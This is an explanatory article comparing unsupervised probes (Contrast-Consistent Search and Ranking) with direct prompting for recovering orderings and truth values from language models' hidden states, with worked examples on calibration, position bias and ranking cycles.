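# Finding what a language model knows about rankings: contrast-consistent probes compared with direct prompting

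## Asking a model and reading its hidden states

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, contain a good deal of information about order, such as which country is larger, which adjective is stronger or which product review is more favourable. Direct prompting gets such an ordering by asking the model in words and reading its answer. Probing uses a small extra function, called a probe, to read the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared the two and proposed Contrast-Consistent Ranking (CCR), a probe that learns to order items without ever seeing a correct answer. CCR extends Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for telling true statements from false ones, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022).

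### From text to output scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, set out the arithmetic for the transformer, the standard design. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to what is already there:

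vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update

Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at the end of a question can reflect the words before it. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Because layers add to the vector, what an early layer computes can persist to the end even if no later layer uses it.

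After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities and uses those to pick or sample the next token. Someone who asks "Is Canada larger than China?" can read the model's answer, or compare the logits for "Yes" and "No" to see how close the choice was. Both methods count as direct prompting because they use only the model's output.

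### Scoring a ranking

A ranking task consists of a set of items and a criterion for ordering them. For example, the items might be Russia, Canada, China and the United States, and the criterion might be total area. The correct order is then Russia (about 17.1 million square kilometres), Canada (9.98 million), China (9.60 million) and the United States (9.53 million). A small change in the criterion can change the order, since Canada drops from second place to last if only land is counted, without lakes and rivers.

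Four items make six pairs. Suppose a model returns Russia, China, Canada, United States. It has swapped two neighbours, and only the pair of Canada and China comes out wrong. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, is 5/6, or about 83%. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

tau = 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3

A perfect list has a tau of 1, a reversed list has −1, and a list with as many wrong pairs as right ones has 0. For a single list without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. A model that ranked the four countries by land area would get two pairs wrong (Canada against China, and Canada against the United States), for an accuracy of 4/6 and a tau of 1/3.

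The prompt in the country task doesn't give the areas, so the model must have learned them in training. Stoehr and colleagues compiled 69 lists that test stored facts like these, mostly from Wikipedia, on subjects ranging from lakes by depth to Puccini's operas by premiere date. Other rankings depend on a text in the prompt. In one task they wrote by hand, the model has to order six people by wealth: An owns 100 dollars, Tom owns 50 more and Sam 75 more, Jenny is the richest with 1,000, and Emily and Muhammad have 5 and 10. A model that misplaces Canada may never have learned its area, but a model that misplaces Sam had all the information it needed in the prompt, and either did not work out the order or did not report it.

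### What a probe does

A probe takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property from it, while the model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe does this in the simplest way available. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b the constant. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction a state lies. To rank countries, one can run the model on "The size of Canada is", "The size of China is" and so on, take one hidden state per country, and sort the countries by score. If the direction corresponds to area, the countries will be sorted by area.

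The work lies in finding the weights. For a supervised probe, a researcher supplies correct answers, such as which of two countries is larger, adjusts the weights until the predictions match, and then tests the probe on items that it has not seen. An unsupervised probe has to manage without correct answers, and the trick of Burns and colleagues was to put logic in their place. They built contrast pairs, which are two prompts identical except for opposite answers:

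- "Is Canada larger than China? Yes"
- "Is Canada larger than China? No"

Each contrast pair has two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and exactly one of them is true. Their hidden states at the final token differ because the words "Yes" and "No" differ. If the model represents truth in some usable form, the hidden states also differ because only one statement is true. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for weights that give the two statements in each pair opposite truth values, across many pairs at once.

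Such a search can find an axis without determining which end means "true" or "large". Stoehr and colleagues therefore counted a ranking and its exact reverse as equally correct. This is fair to the probe, but it inflates the scores. Pairwise accuracy can no longer fall below 50%. If the better direction is chosen separately for each list, random orderings of four items average 25/36, or about 69%, which corresponds to a tau of 0.39. This inflation from guessing shrinks as lists get longer.

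### Why the answer and the hidden state can differ

The model computes its logits from the last hidden state, so that state contains everything the logits express and can contain more. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost between the two in *What do your logits know?*. They showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked whether a certain object was present, requiring a one-word answer. Linear probes on the best hidden state recovered almost everything about the scene, including the colours and number of objects, which the question had not mentioned. The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", contained mainly information relevant to the answer, such as how badly noise had degraded the picture. Most of this loss is harmless, because a yes-or-no answer should leave out the other details. Probing becomes interesting for rankings when the lost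 information includes the correct answer.

This can happen because the output layer learns to predict likely text, which is not always true. Burns and colleagues point out that a model that imitates human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions. A bias towards one answer word can also lower accuracy. When Burns and colleagues shifted the threshold between the two possible answers so that each came up half the time, average accuracy across five models rose from 62.8% to 67.2%. This correction, called calibration, changes nothing inside the model, so the information behind the extra correct answers was already in the logits.

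Format can have the same effect on a larger scale. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Supervised linear probes picked the larger number more than 90% of the time. The models' own answers were right 50% to 70% of the time, and two models almost always named the second number, whatever the values. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

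Burns and colleagues also tested misleading context by placing a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting models to imitate the errors. For one model, UnifiedQA, calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the clearest illustration of the idea that a model's answer can change while the information inside it stays the same, but it comes from only one of six models, and most of the others hardly reacted to the prefix.

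False context still misleads recent models. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six of them on questions that each had answered correctly with no context. When given a false passage, they gave the wrong answer it suggested 75.38% of the time. This result covers only the models' answers, so it cannot show whether their hidden states still contained the right one. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that in a small model, Qwen3-4B Base, the neurons most responsible for pushing it towards the answer suggested by misleading examples were mainly in layers 33 to 35, late in the computation, although earlier layers may also play a part. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) argues that when irrelevant text such as "Computers are useful" precedes "The capital of Germany is", weaker support for "Berlin" need not mean that the model has lost the information about Germany. Both that information and the irrelevant content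 can be present at the position from which the model predicts.

However, context can change a model's hidden states as well as its answers. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a statement as non-factual in an empty context and as factual in the middle of a long conversation. A probe would then misclassify the statement.

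### Decodable, used and stated

People often summarize such findings by saying that a model "knows more than it says", a phrase that covers three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. An ordering is decodable if a probe can recover it from hidden states for items outside the probe's training data. The model uses the ordering if its later computation draws on that information to produce the output. The model can state the ordering if it outputs that ordering when prompted.

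High probe accuracy suggests only that information can be decoded from the hidden states, and even that is uncertain. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that a probe may learn the task itself instead of extracting what the model has encoded. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Barez and colleagues recommend this check and the use of the simplest probe adequate for the task. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, since a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

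Whether the model uses the information is a causal question, usually tested by removing the probe's direction from the hidden states and checking whether the answers change. If they do, that is evidence of use, provided the removal did not damage something else. If they don't, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes two conditions that are easily confused with use: that a state carries information about something, and that the system can exploit it. Decoding with a probe offers a simple test of both, but a system may not use information it can exploit. Yuchi and colleagues write of their own result that "Probing reveals representation, not usage."

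Measurements of what a model can state depend on how it is asked. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gave three models factual questions and defined knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. This is pairwise accuracy again, applied to candidate answers. The paper compared scores from different sources. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two correct candidates and four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Scoring each answer by the probability that the model Gemma would generate it ordered three pairs correctly. Scoring by the probability that Gemma would call the answer true, when asked to check it, ordered five correctly, and a supervised probe on the hidden states ordered all eight correctly.

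Across the study, the probe beat the best way of asking by an average of 40% in relative terms. The margin was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, where asking the model to check answers worked comparatively well. The size of such a gap always depends on which prompts and probes researchers tried, and a better prompt can close part of it without any change to the model.

The same holds for rankings, and model size is a further complication. Stoehr and colleagues found that CCR outperformed prompting in two models with little more than 100 million parameters and at least matched it in one with 7 billion, which would fit the idea that larger models state more of what they encode. But larger Qwen3 models were more likely to adopt the wrong answer that misleading examples suggested, according to *When Context Misleads*. The shifts reported in *Linear representations in language models can change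 dramatically over a conversation* also appeared more dramatic in larger models, which is a problem for probes as well as prompts. When does a probe recover more of an ordering than asking does, and does the difference shrink as models grow?

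## Getting a ranking by prompting, and where the answers conflict

A ranking must include every item exactly once, but a language model replying freely may leave one out or answer "It depends". Stoehr and colleagues prevented this with constrained decoding, which ignores all tokens outside a short list of permitted answers and selects the permitted answer with the highest logit. The model then always gives a usable answer, even when it has no relevant information. They tried this with three forms of prompt, which differ in how many items the model considers at once.

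### Pairwise, pointwise and listwise prompts

The pairwise template is "Is {item A} more in terms of {criterion} than {item B}?", and the permitted answers are "Yes" and "No". An item gets a point for each comparison it wins, and its total determines its rank. If two items tie, the one with the higher sum of logit scores across its comparisons ranks higher.

Counting wins can produce the right ranking even when some of the pairwise answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets five of the six country pairs right but answers that the United States is larger than Canada. Russia then has three wins, and Canada, China and the United States have one each. The tie-break decides the order of those three, which may still be correct if the model gave its wrong answer with low confidence.

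The pointwise template is "On a scale from 0 to 10, the {criterion} of {item} is", with the eleven whole numbers as permitted answers. Sorting the items by score gives a ranking, and the scores cannot contradict one another. But they are coarse, and a model could reasonably give Canada, China and the United States the same score for area because they differ by less than 5%. Stoehr and colleagues broke such ties by the logit of the chosen number. This is a weak signal because a higher logit for "2" indicates stronger support for that answer, not necessarily a larger country.

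The listwise template names all the items: "Order by {criterion}. Options: 'A' {item A}, 'B' {item B}... The correct ordering is:". The model picks a letter, the program adds that letter to the prompt and removes it from the permitted answers, and the model picks again until none remain. The model can't undo an early mistake, which stays in the prompt. The order of the options also affects the picks, so Stoehr and colleagues shuffled the options and repeated the process several times.

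| Form | Model calls for N items | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Pairwise, both orders | N(N − 1) | 90 | 9,900 |
| Pointwise | N | 10 | 100 |
| Listwise, per shuffle | N − 1 picks | 9 | 99 |

Listwise prompting can rank a long list in one call, but its results become unstable as lists grow. In *Beyond Sampling*, Do, Han and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to find the most relevant of 1,000 passages for a search query. One randomly chosen answer scored 42.1 on NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the top ten places are filled. Generating eight lists, having the model rank those lists eight times and combining the results raised the score to 55.2, but took sixteen calls instead of one.

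### Correcting for answer words and order

To calibrate the pairwise answers, Stoehr and colleagues computed the mean logits of "Yes" and "No" over all pairwise prompts and subtracted each mean from that word's logit. In the invented example below, the means are 5.3 for "Yes" and 3.7 for "No".

| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Calibrated "Yes" | Calibrated "No" | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
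| Is Russia larger than Canada? | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | Yes |
| Is Canada larger than China? | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Yes |
| Is the United States larger than Canada? | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| Is China larger than Russia? | 4.8 | 4.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | No |

Before calibration, the model answers "Yes" to all four questions and gets two right. Afterwards it gets all four right. The method works best when about half of the correct answers are "Yes". If every question named the larger country first, calibration would turn some correct answers into wrong ones. Asking about each pair in both orders avoids this, since "Yes" is then the correct answer to exactly one of the two questions.

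In this template, a bias towards "Yes" is also a bias towards the item named first. Other templates ask the model to choose between option A and option B, and there a model may favour one position directly. Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-RankFusion*, a study of ranking passages for web searches, corrected for this by averaging over both orders:

score(i above j) = (δ_ij − δ_ji) / 2

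Here δ_ij is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" when item i is option A, and δ_ji is the same difference when item j is option A. Suppose that with Canada as option A and China as option B, the logits are 4.0 for "A" and 5.0 for "B", so δ is −1. With the countries swapped, the logits are 2.0 and 5.0, so δ is −3. "B" has the higher logit both times, so the two answers contradict each other. The averaged score for Canada above China is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts into a probability of 73%. Averaging cancels the bias towards "B" if it is equally strong in both orders.

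Changing the prompt is a less dependable remedy. When Zeng and colleagues added a worked example showing one pair in both orders, the average bias of Llama-3-70B almost disappeared. But the same example gave GPT-4, which had shown hardly any bias without it, a strong bias towards the first passage.

### Verdicts that flip

The usual test for position bias swaps the two items and checks whether the model still picks the same one. A model that picked at random would fail this test half the time, and one that always picked the first item would fail every time.

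In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the test on ten models of that period. When the models judged which of two summaries was more coherent, between 53% and 78% of their judgments stayed the same after the swap. For the order of events in a story, a more objective question, the range was 56% to 92%.

Newer models still change their answers when the two options are swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 news articles, with each summary cut to about a tenth of its article's length. When the models had to choose a winner, the share of pairs whose winner changed with the order ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before it answers, to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The models usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt,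 so moving the article from the start to the end could reverse the bias. Allowing the answer "Equal" and having the models judge criterion by criterion reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested frontier reasoning models on a harder problem. They took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers, planted one flaw in a copy of each, and asked models which version was sounder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It was therefore right in one order and wrong in the other for about 46% of pairs. That share was roughly one in six for the newer Opus 5 and Fable 5. These shares are high partly because the benchmark leaves out pairs that several models had found easy.

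When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation in that order identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so the correct choice was rarely luck. The model could find the flaw, but whether it did depended on which design came first.

High flip rates damage a ranking less than one might expect, because flips are concentrated among items that are close together. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had models compare school texts by reading ease and checked the results against teachers' ratings. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts overall, yet its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5.4-mini. Its few stable verdicts were mostly about texts far apart in difficulty, which are enough to establish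 the broad order but not the order in the middle of the list.

Pointwise scoring, in which a model scores one text at a time against a written rubric, avoids contradictions between pairs, but the order of the rubric can still affect the ranking. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that switching from a fixed rubric order to a balanced mix of orders changed GPT-OSS-120B's top-ranked text in 21% to 38% of cases.

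A model's hidden states contain some information about whether its verdict will flip when the order of a pair is reversed. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict flips using activations from only one order. On unseen pairs, the probes beat a baseline without access to activations in all four models tested. However, they needed labelled examples of flips for training, and they predict whether a verdict is unstable, not which verdict is right.

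### Cycles among three items

In the country example, the model ranked Canada above China, China above the United States, and the United States above Canada. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that counts such cycles using only the number of wins each item has. The number of cycles is the number of triples of items minus the number of pairs of wins by the same item. Four countries form four triples. Russia's three wins form three pairs, and the other countries have one win each and so form none, which leaves one cycle.

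If verdicts were random, about a quarter of triples would form cycles. Measured rates are far lower, and most of the conflict comes from flips. Zeng and colleagues compared all pairs among 100 passages per search query, which gives 161,700 triples. Their seven models averaged between 10 and 105 strict cycles per query, less than 0.07% of triples. But the study recorded each flip as a tie, and ties can also conflict. For example, A may tie with B and B with C, yet C beats A. Including these conflicts, 2.6% to 6.0% of triples were inconsistent. Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles in any of their six models. Zarei and colleagues compared summaries. Among triples whose three verdicts all stayed the same after the swap, at most 1.7% formed a cycle, but in some settings fewer than a fifth of triples met that condition.

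Cycles are more common in other tasks. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Similar items are again the main source of inconsistency. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts generally became less transitive as the systems it compared came closer in quality.

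Even when few triples form cycles, many rankings can be affected. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four models compared eight summaries of each document for coherence, and only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles. But each document had 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, the share reached two thirds with one model.

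A ranking without cycles can still be wrong. A model that always chose the first-named item would produce a transitive ranking if the questions followed the order of the list. In the 2024 tests by Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B had no cycles in 95% of samples of five summaries. Yet only 60% of its verdicts stayed the same when the two summaries were swapped, and 64% agreed with human judgements. A ranking without cycles can also change when the model is asked again. Pokharel and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to prioritize people for housing and emergency care. On all four datasets, Llama-3 had the fewest cycles, but Qwen2.5 gave the most repeatable rankings.

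These conflicts matter more with a sorting algorithm, which saves calls by assuming the answers are transitive and skipping some comparisons. Zeng and colleagues tried bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps them if needed. When the passages started in reverse order of an ordinary search engine's ranking, Mixtral's NDCG@10 fell from 65.1 to 39.9, and GPT-4's from 72.0 to 67.7. Heapsort, which compares items in a different sequence, lost at most about three points.

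Repeating the questions helps only if the conflicts are random errors around a single underlying order. The standard model of such errors, Bradley–Terry, gives each item a strength, and the larger the gap between two items, the more likely the stronger one is to win. It implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of this rule in every model and dataset tested, too many to be explained by independent noise around any one ordering. Its examples include choices in moral dilemmas, which may have no single correct order, so the result may not carry over to factual rankings that do have one, such as countries by area.

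### What prompted comparisons draw on

A model could answer "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" by recalling both lengths and comparing them. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested whether models do this. They asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare items on ten properties, from river length to stadium capacity, and separately asked for each value. The orderings implied by the stated values were consistently more accurate than the direct comparisons. Models often named the wrong river as longer even when the lengths they stated gave the right answer.

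The order of the two names had the largest effect on the choice. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often. Models also tended to choose better-known items and, to a lesser degree, items whose names often appear near words such as "longest". For the smallest models, these surface cues predicted the choice better than the models' own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their numbers more when those numbers were accurate, while models with 7 to 8 billion showed no such pattern.

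So a probe that ranks rivers by length more accurately than a pairwise prompt may have recovered only information that could also be obtained by prompting the model for each river's length.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, traced how these habits develop. At successive points in training, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from three features: how often each name had appeared in the training text so far, which item came first in the prompt, and the true values. They then removed one feature at a time. The dominant feature at each point was the one whose removal worsened the predictions most.

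Small models with 163 million parameters went through three phases when 0.1% of their training text consisted of correct comparisons. They first chose the country mentioned more often, then the country in a particular position, and finally the larger country. With 0.01% or none, they stayed in the second phase. With 1%, they skipped it.

The frequency phase arose because a few countries appear very often in the text and most appear rarely. Frequency is a useful guide to area, since larger countries tend to get more mentions. When the researchers evened out how often each country was mentioned, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. The researchers also tested whether models used correlated properties, such as population or economic output, in place of area, but the best-fitting regression did not require them.

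The same order of phases appeared in OLMo-2, a family of larger models trained on ordinary text. When comparing countries by area, the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters stayed in the position phase throughout the main stage of training. The 13-billion version began to follow the true values after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. At the end of the main stage, the 32-billion version answered correctly in both orders for 78% of country pairs, but for only 53% of pairs when comparing universities by student numbers. In another 37% of the university pairs, it chose whichever university came first.

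The regression shows which features predict a model's answers, but not what the model has stored. The numbers that Lehmann and colleagues obtained by asking for values suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model may have stored the areas even if it picks by position. A probe could improve most on a pairwise prompt in this case. Neither study examined hidden states, so neither shows that a probe would succeed.

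### Reasoning first, and models with closed weights

A prompted model can work out an answer in steps, using each step as input to the next. For example, it can write down the lengths of two rivers and then compare them. A probe applied to the hidden state at the end of the question can recover only what the model has computed by that point. Running the probe after the model has written out its reasoning would recover later results too, but that combines probing with prompting.

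Whether reasoning helps depends on the model and the measure. When Lehmann and colleagues had Qwen3 models reason before answering, the models' comparisons became 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate and agreed more often with the numbers they stated, though agreement was still far from complete. In many of the reasoning texts the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. In earlier tests by Liu and colleagues, written reasoning often made verdicts less transitive. For Llama-3-8B, the share of five-summary samples whose comparisons contained no cycle fell from 91% to 65%, possibly because the model applied a different standard in each comparison.

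Prompting also works on models with private weights, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 5. Outside users cannot probe these models because a probe needs access to hidden states. They can average token probabilities over both orders of the two items if the service returns those probabilities. If it returns only text, they can ask each question once in each order and count the items as tied when the two answers disagree about which ranks higher.

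## Contrast-consistent search: separating true from false without labels

Burns and colleagues built Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on the rule that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to the same question. The method turns this rule into a loss and trains a probe to minimise it.

### From a question to two hidden states

CCS starts with contrast pairs, which are two versions of the same question with opposite answers, such as "Yes" and "No", or "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The researcher runs the model on both versions and keeps the hidden state of the last token, usually from the last layer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that in models that read from left to right, the two versions have identical hidden states up to the answer word. The hidden states can therefore differ only at the end of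 the prompt.

The difference between the words "Yes" and "No" can easily drown out the difference between a true statement and a false one. When Gorbett and colleagues took measurements on short factual statements, the constant gap between "Yes" and "No" states was typically 1.7 times as large as the variation from one statement to the next, and in one model 4.2 times. CCS therefore subtracts each group's own mean:

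normalised "Yes" state = "Yes" state − mean of all "Yes" states

normalised "No" state = "No" state − mean of all "No" states

The invented example below shows where the states of four questions lie along a single direction.

| Question | Correct answer | "Yes" state | "No" state | "Yes", normalised | "No", normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Russia larger than Canada? | Yes | 6 | −6 | 1 | −1 |
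| Is Canada larger than China? | Yes | 6 | −6 | 1 | −1 |
| Is the United States larger than Canada? | No | 4 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| Is China larger than Russia? | No | 4 | −4 | −1 | 1 |

Before the subtraction, the sign shows only which word ended the prompt. Afterwards, the sign is positive for the four true statements and negative for the four false ones.

This works because half the correct answers are "Yes". If all of them were "Yes", every "Yes" state would lie at 6, and subtracting the mean would erase the truth value along with the word. Burns and colleagues used balanced datasets throughout, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* warns that the method may depend on this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS on solutions to school mathematics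 problems. Compared with training on a balanced set, it did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well or better when all were incorrect. As with calibration, a ranking task can avoid the problem by including each pair in both orders.

### The two terms of the loss

A linear probe converts each normalised state h into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · h + b)

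Here σ is the logistic function, also called a sigmoid. Training then looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise a loss, which is the sum of two terms averaged over all contrast pairs. With p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, they are:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
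| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The consistency term is zero whenever the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe with all its weights at zero meets this condition by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The confidence term is zero whenever one of the two probabilities is 0. On its own, it allows a useless probe with a constant so negative that every statement gets a probability near 0. The sum of the two terms is small only if one version of the statement gets a probability near 1 and the other gets a probability near 0.

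Even then the probe may have found nothing of interest. If the states in the country example are not normalised, the probe gives every "Yes" version a probability of at least 0.98 and every "No" version one of at most 0.02. Its average loss is about 0.0002, but it answers "Yes" to everything. Gorbett and colleagues saw such probes reach losses of around 0.0001, while probes that tracked truth had losses of around 0.01. Low loss is therefore an unreliable way to choose between probes, which can differ from one training run to the next because the starting weights are random. Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. Gorbett and colleagues first discard any probe whose output barely changes from one question to the next. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that features other than truth can also satisfy the loss after normalisation.

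The confidence term does more than rule out the answer 0.5. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7b. They used a slightly different confidence term and a probe without the constant b, so the probe could not set every probability near 0. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, but fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. Changing the training to block the 0.5 solution did not restore accuracy.

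Their explanation is that a direction along which the hidden states hardly vary is trivially consistent, because all its scores are close to zero. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with large variation. This helps when truth accounts for much of the variation, so CCS depends on how salient truth is among the model's features. The outcome can also depend on the random starting weights. Over 30 starts, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% on one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but was 100% every time on a dataset of comparisons.

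### Getting an answer, and the missing sign

After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the same thing, the probability that the answer is "Yes". CCS averages them:

probability of "Yes" = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.3, this gives 0.8, so the prediction is "Yes".

The answer is "Yes" if high values mean "true", but nothing in the training ensures that they do. Reversing the signs of w and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. The last two rows of the loss table show such a reversal, and their losses are equal.

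Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that CCS therefore needs labels for evaluation, although it trains without them. Using labels to choose the reading is still common. Canavan and colleagues choose the one with the higher AUROC, the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, uses its training labels for CCS only to choose the reading.

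In principle, logic can show which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in opposite groups. If it is right to separate them, exactly one is true, so the two statements joined by "and" must be false. The group where the probe puts this joint statement is therefore the false one. Burns and colleagues describe this method but did not use it in their evaluations, and it requires a model that represents the truth of compound statements. Using a few questions with known answers would be simpler, but it would require a few labels.

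### A variant without the loss

Burns and colleagues also tried a method that needs no special loss. For each contrast pair, it subtracts the normalised "No" state from the normalised "Yes" state. It then finds the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Questions on one side of zero along this direction get one answer, and the rest get the opposite answer. In the country example, the differences are 2, 2, −2 and −2, so the method separates the questions correctly.

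The method has much in common with CCS, as the formula for the variance of a difference shows:

variance of (s⁺ − s⁻) = variance of s⁺ + variance of s⁻ − 2 × covariance of s⁺ and s⁻

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the positions of the two states along a direction. The variance is large when the positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence, and when one is high while the other is low, which resembles consistency.

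On average, this variant was only about one percentage point less accurate than CCS. According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, such results suggest that the contrast pairs account for much of CCS's accuracy and that the consistency loss may matter little. Researchers have since applied the same variant to pairwise judgements of text.

Classifying statements by the first principal component fails when truth is not the largest source of variation. Schouten and Bloem tested hidden states from the full stop after a statement instead of from the answer word. On the comparisons dataset, the first principal component had an accuracy of 56% and the fourth 94%, while CCS typically reached 92%.

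### Results on six models and ten datasets

The 2022 experiments covered six language models and ten datasets, including product reviews, news topics, questions about a passage and everyday physical reasoning. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest, using about nine prompts per dataset. They compared CCS with calibrated prompting, where the model answered directly without worked examples or reasoning, and with a supervised probe on the same hidden states.

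| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated prompting | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| First principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

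The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. Across the other five models, CCS was on average 4 points more accurate than prompting. That gain is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test questions, since Burns and colleagues put the standard error at no more than about 0.8 points. CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, against 6.1 for calibrated prompting. But the supervised probe was 16.5 points more accurate than prompting, so CCS closed only about a quarter of that gap.

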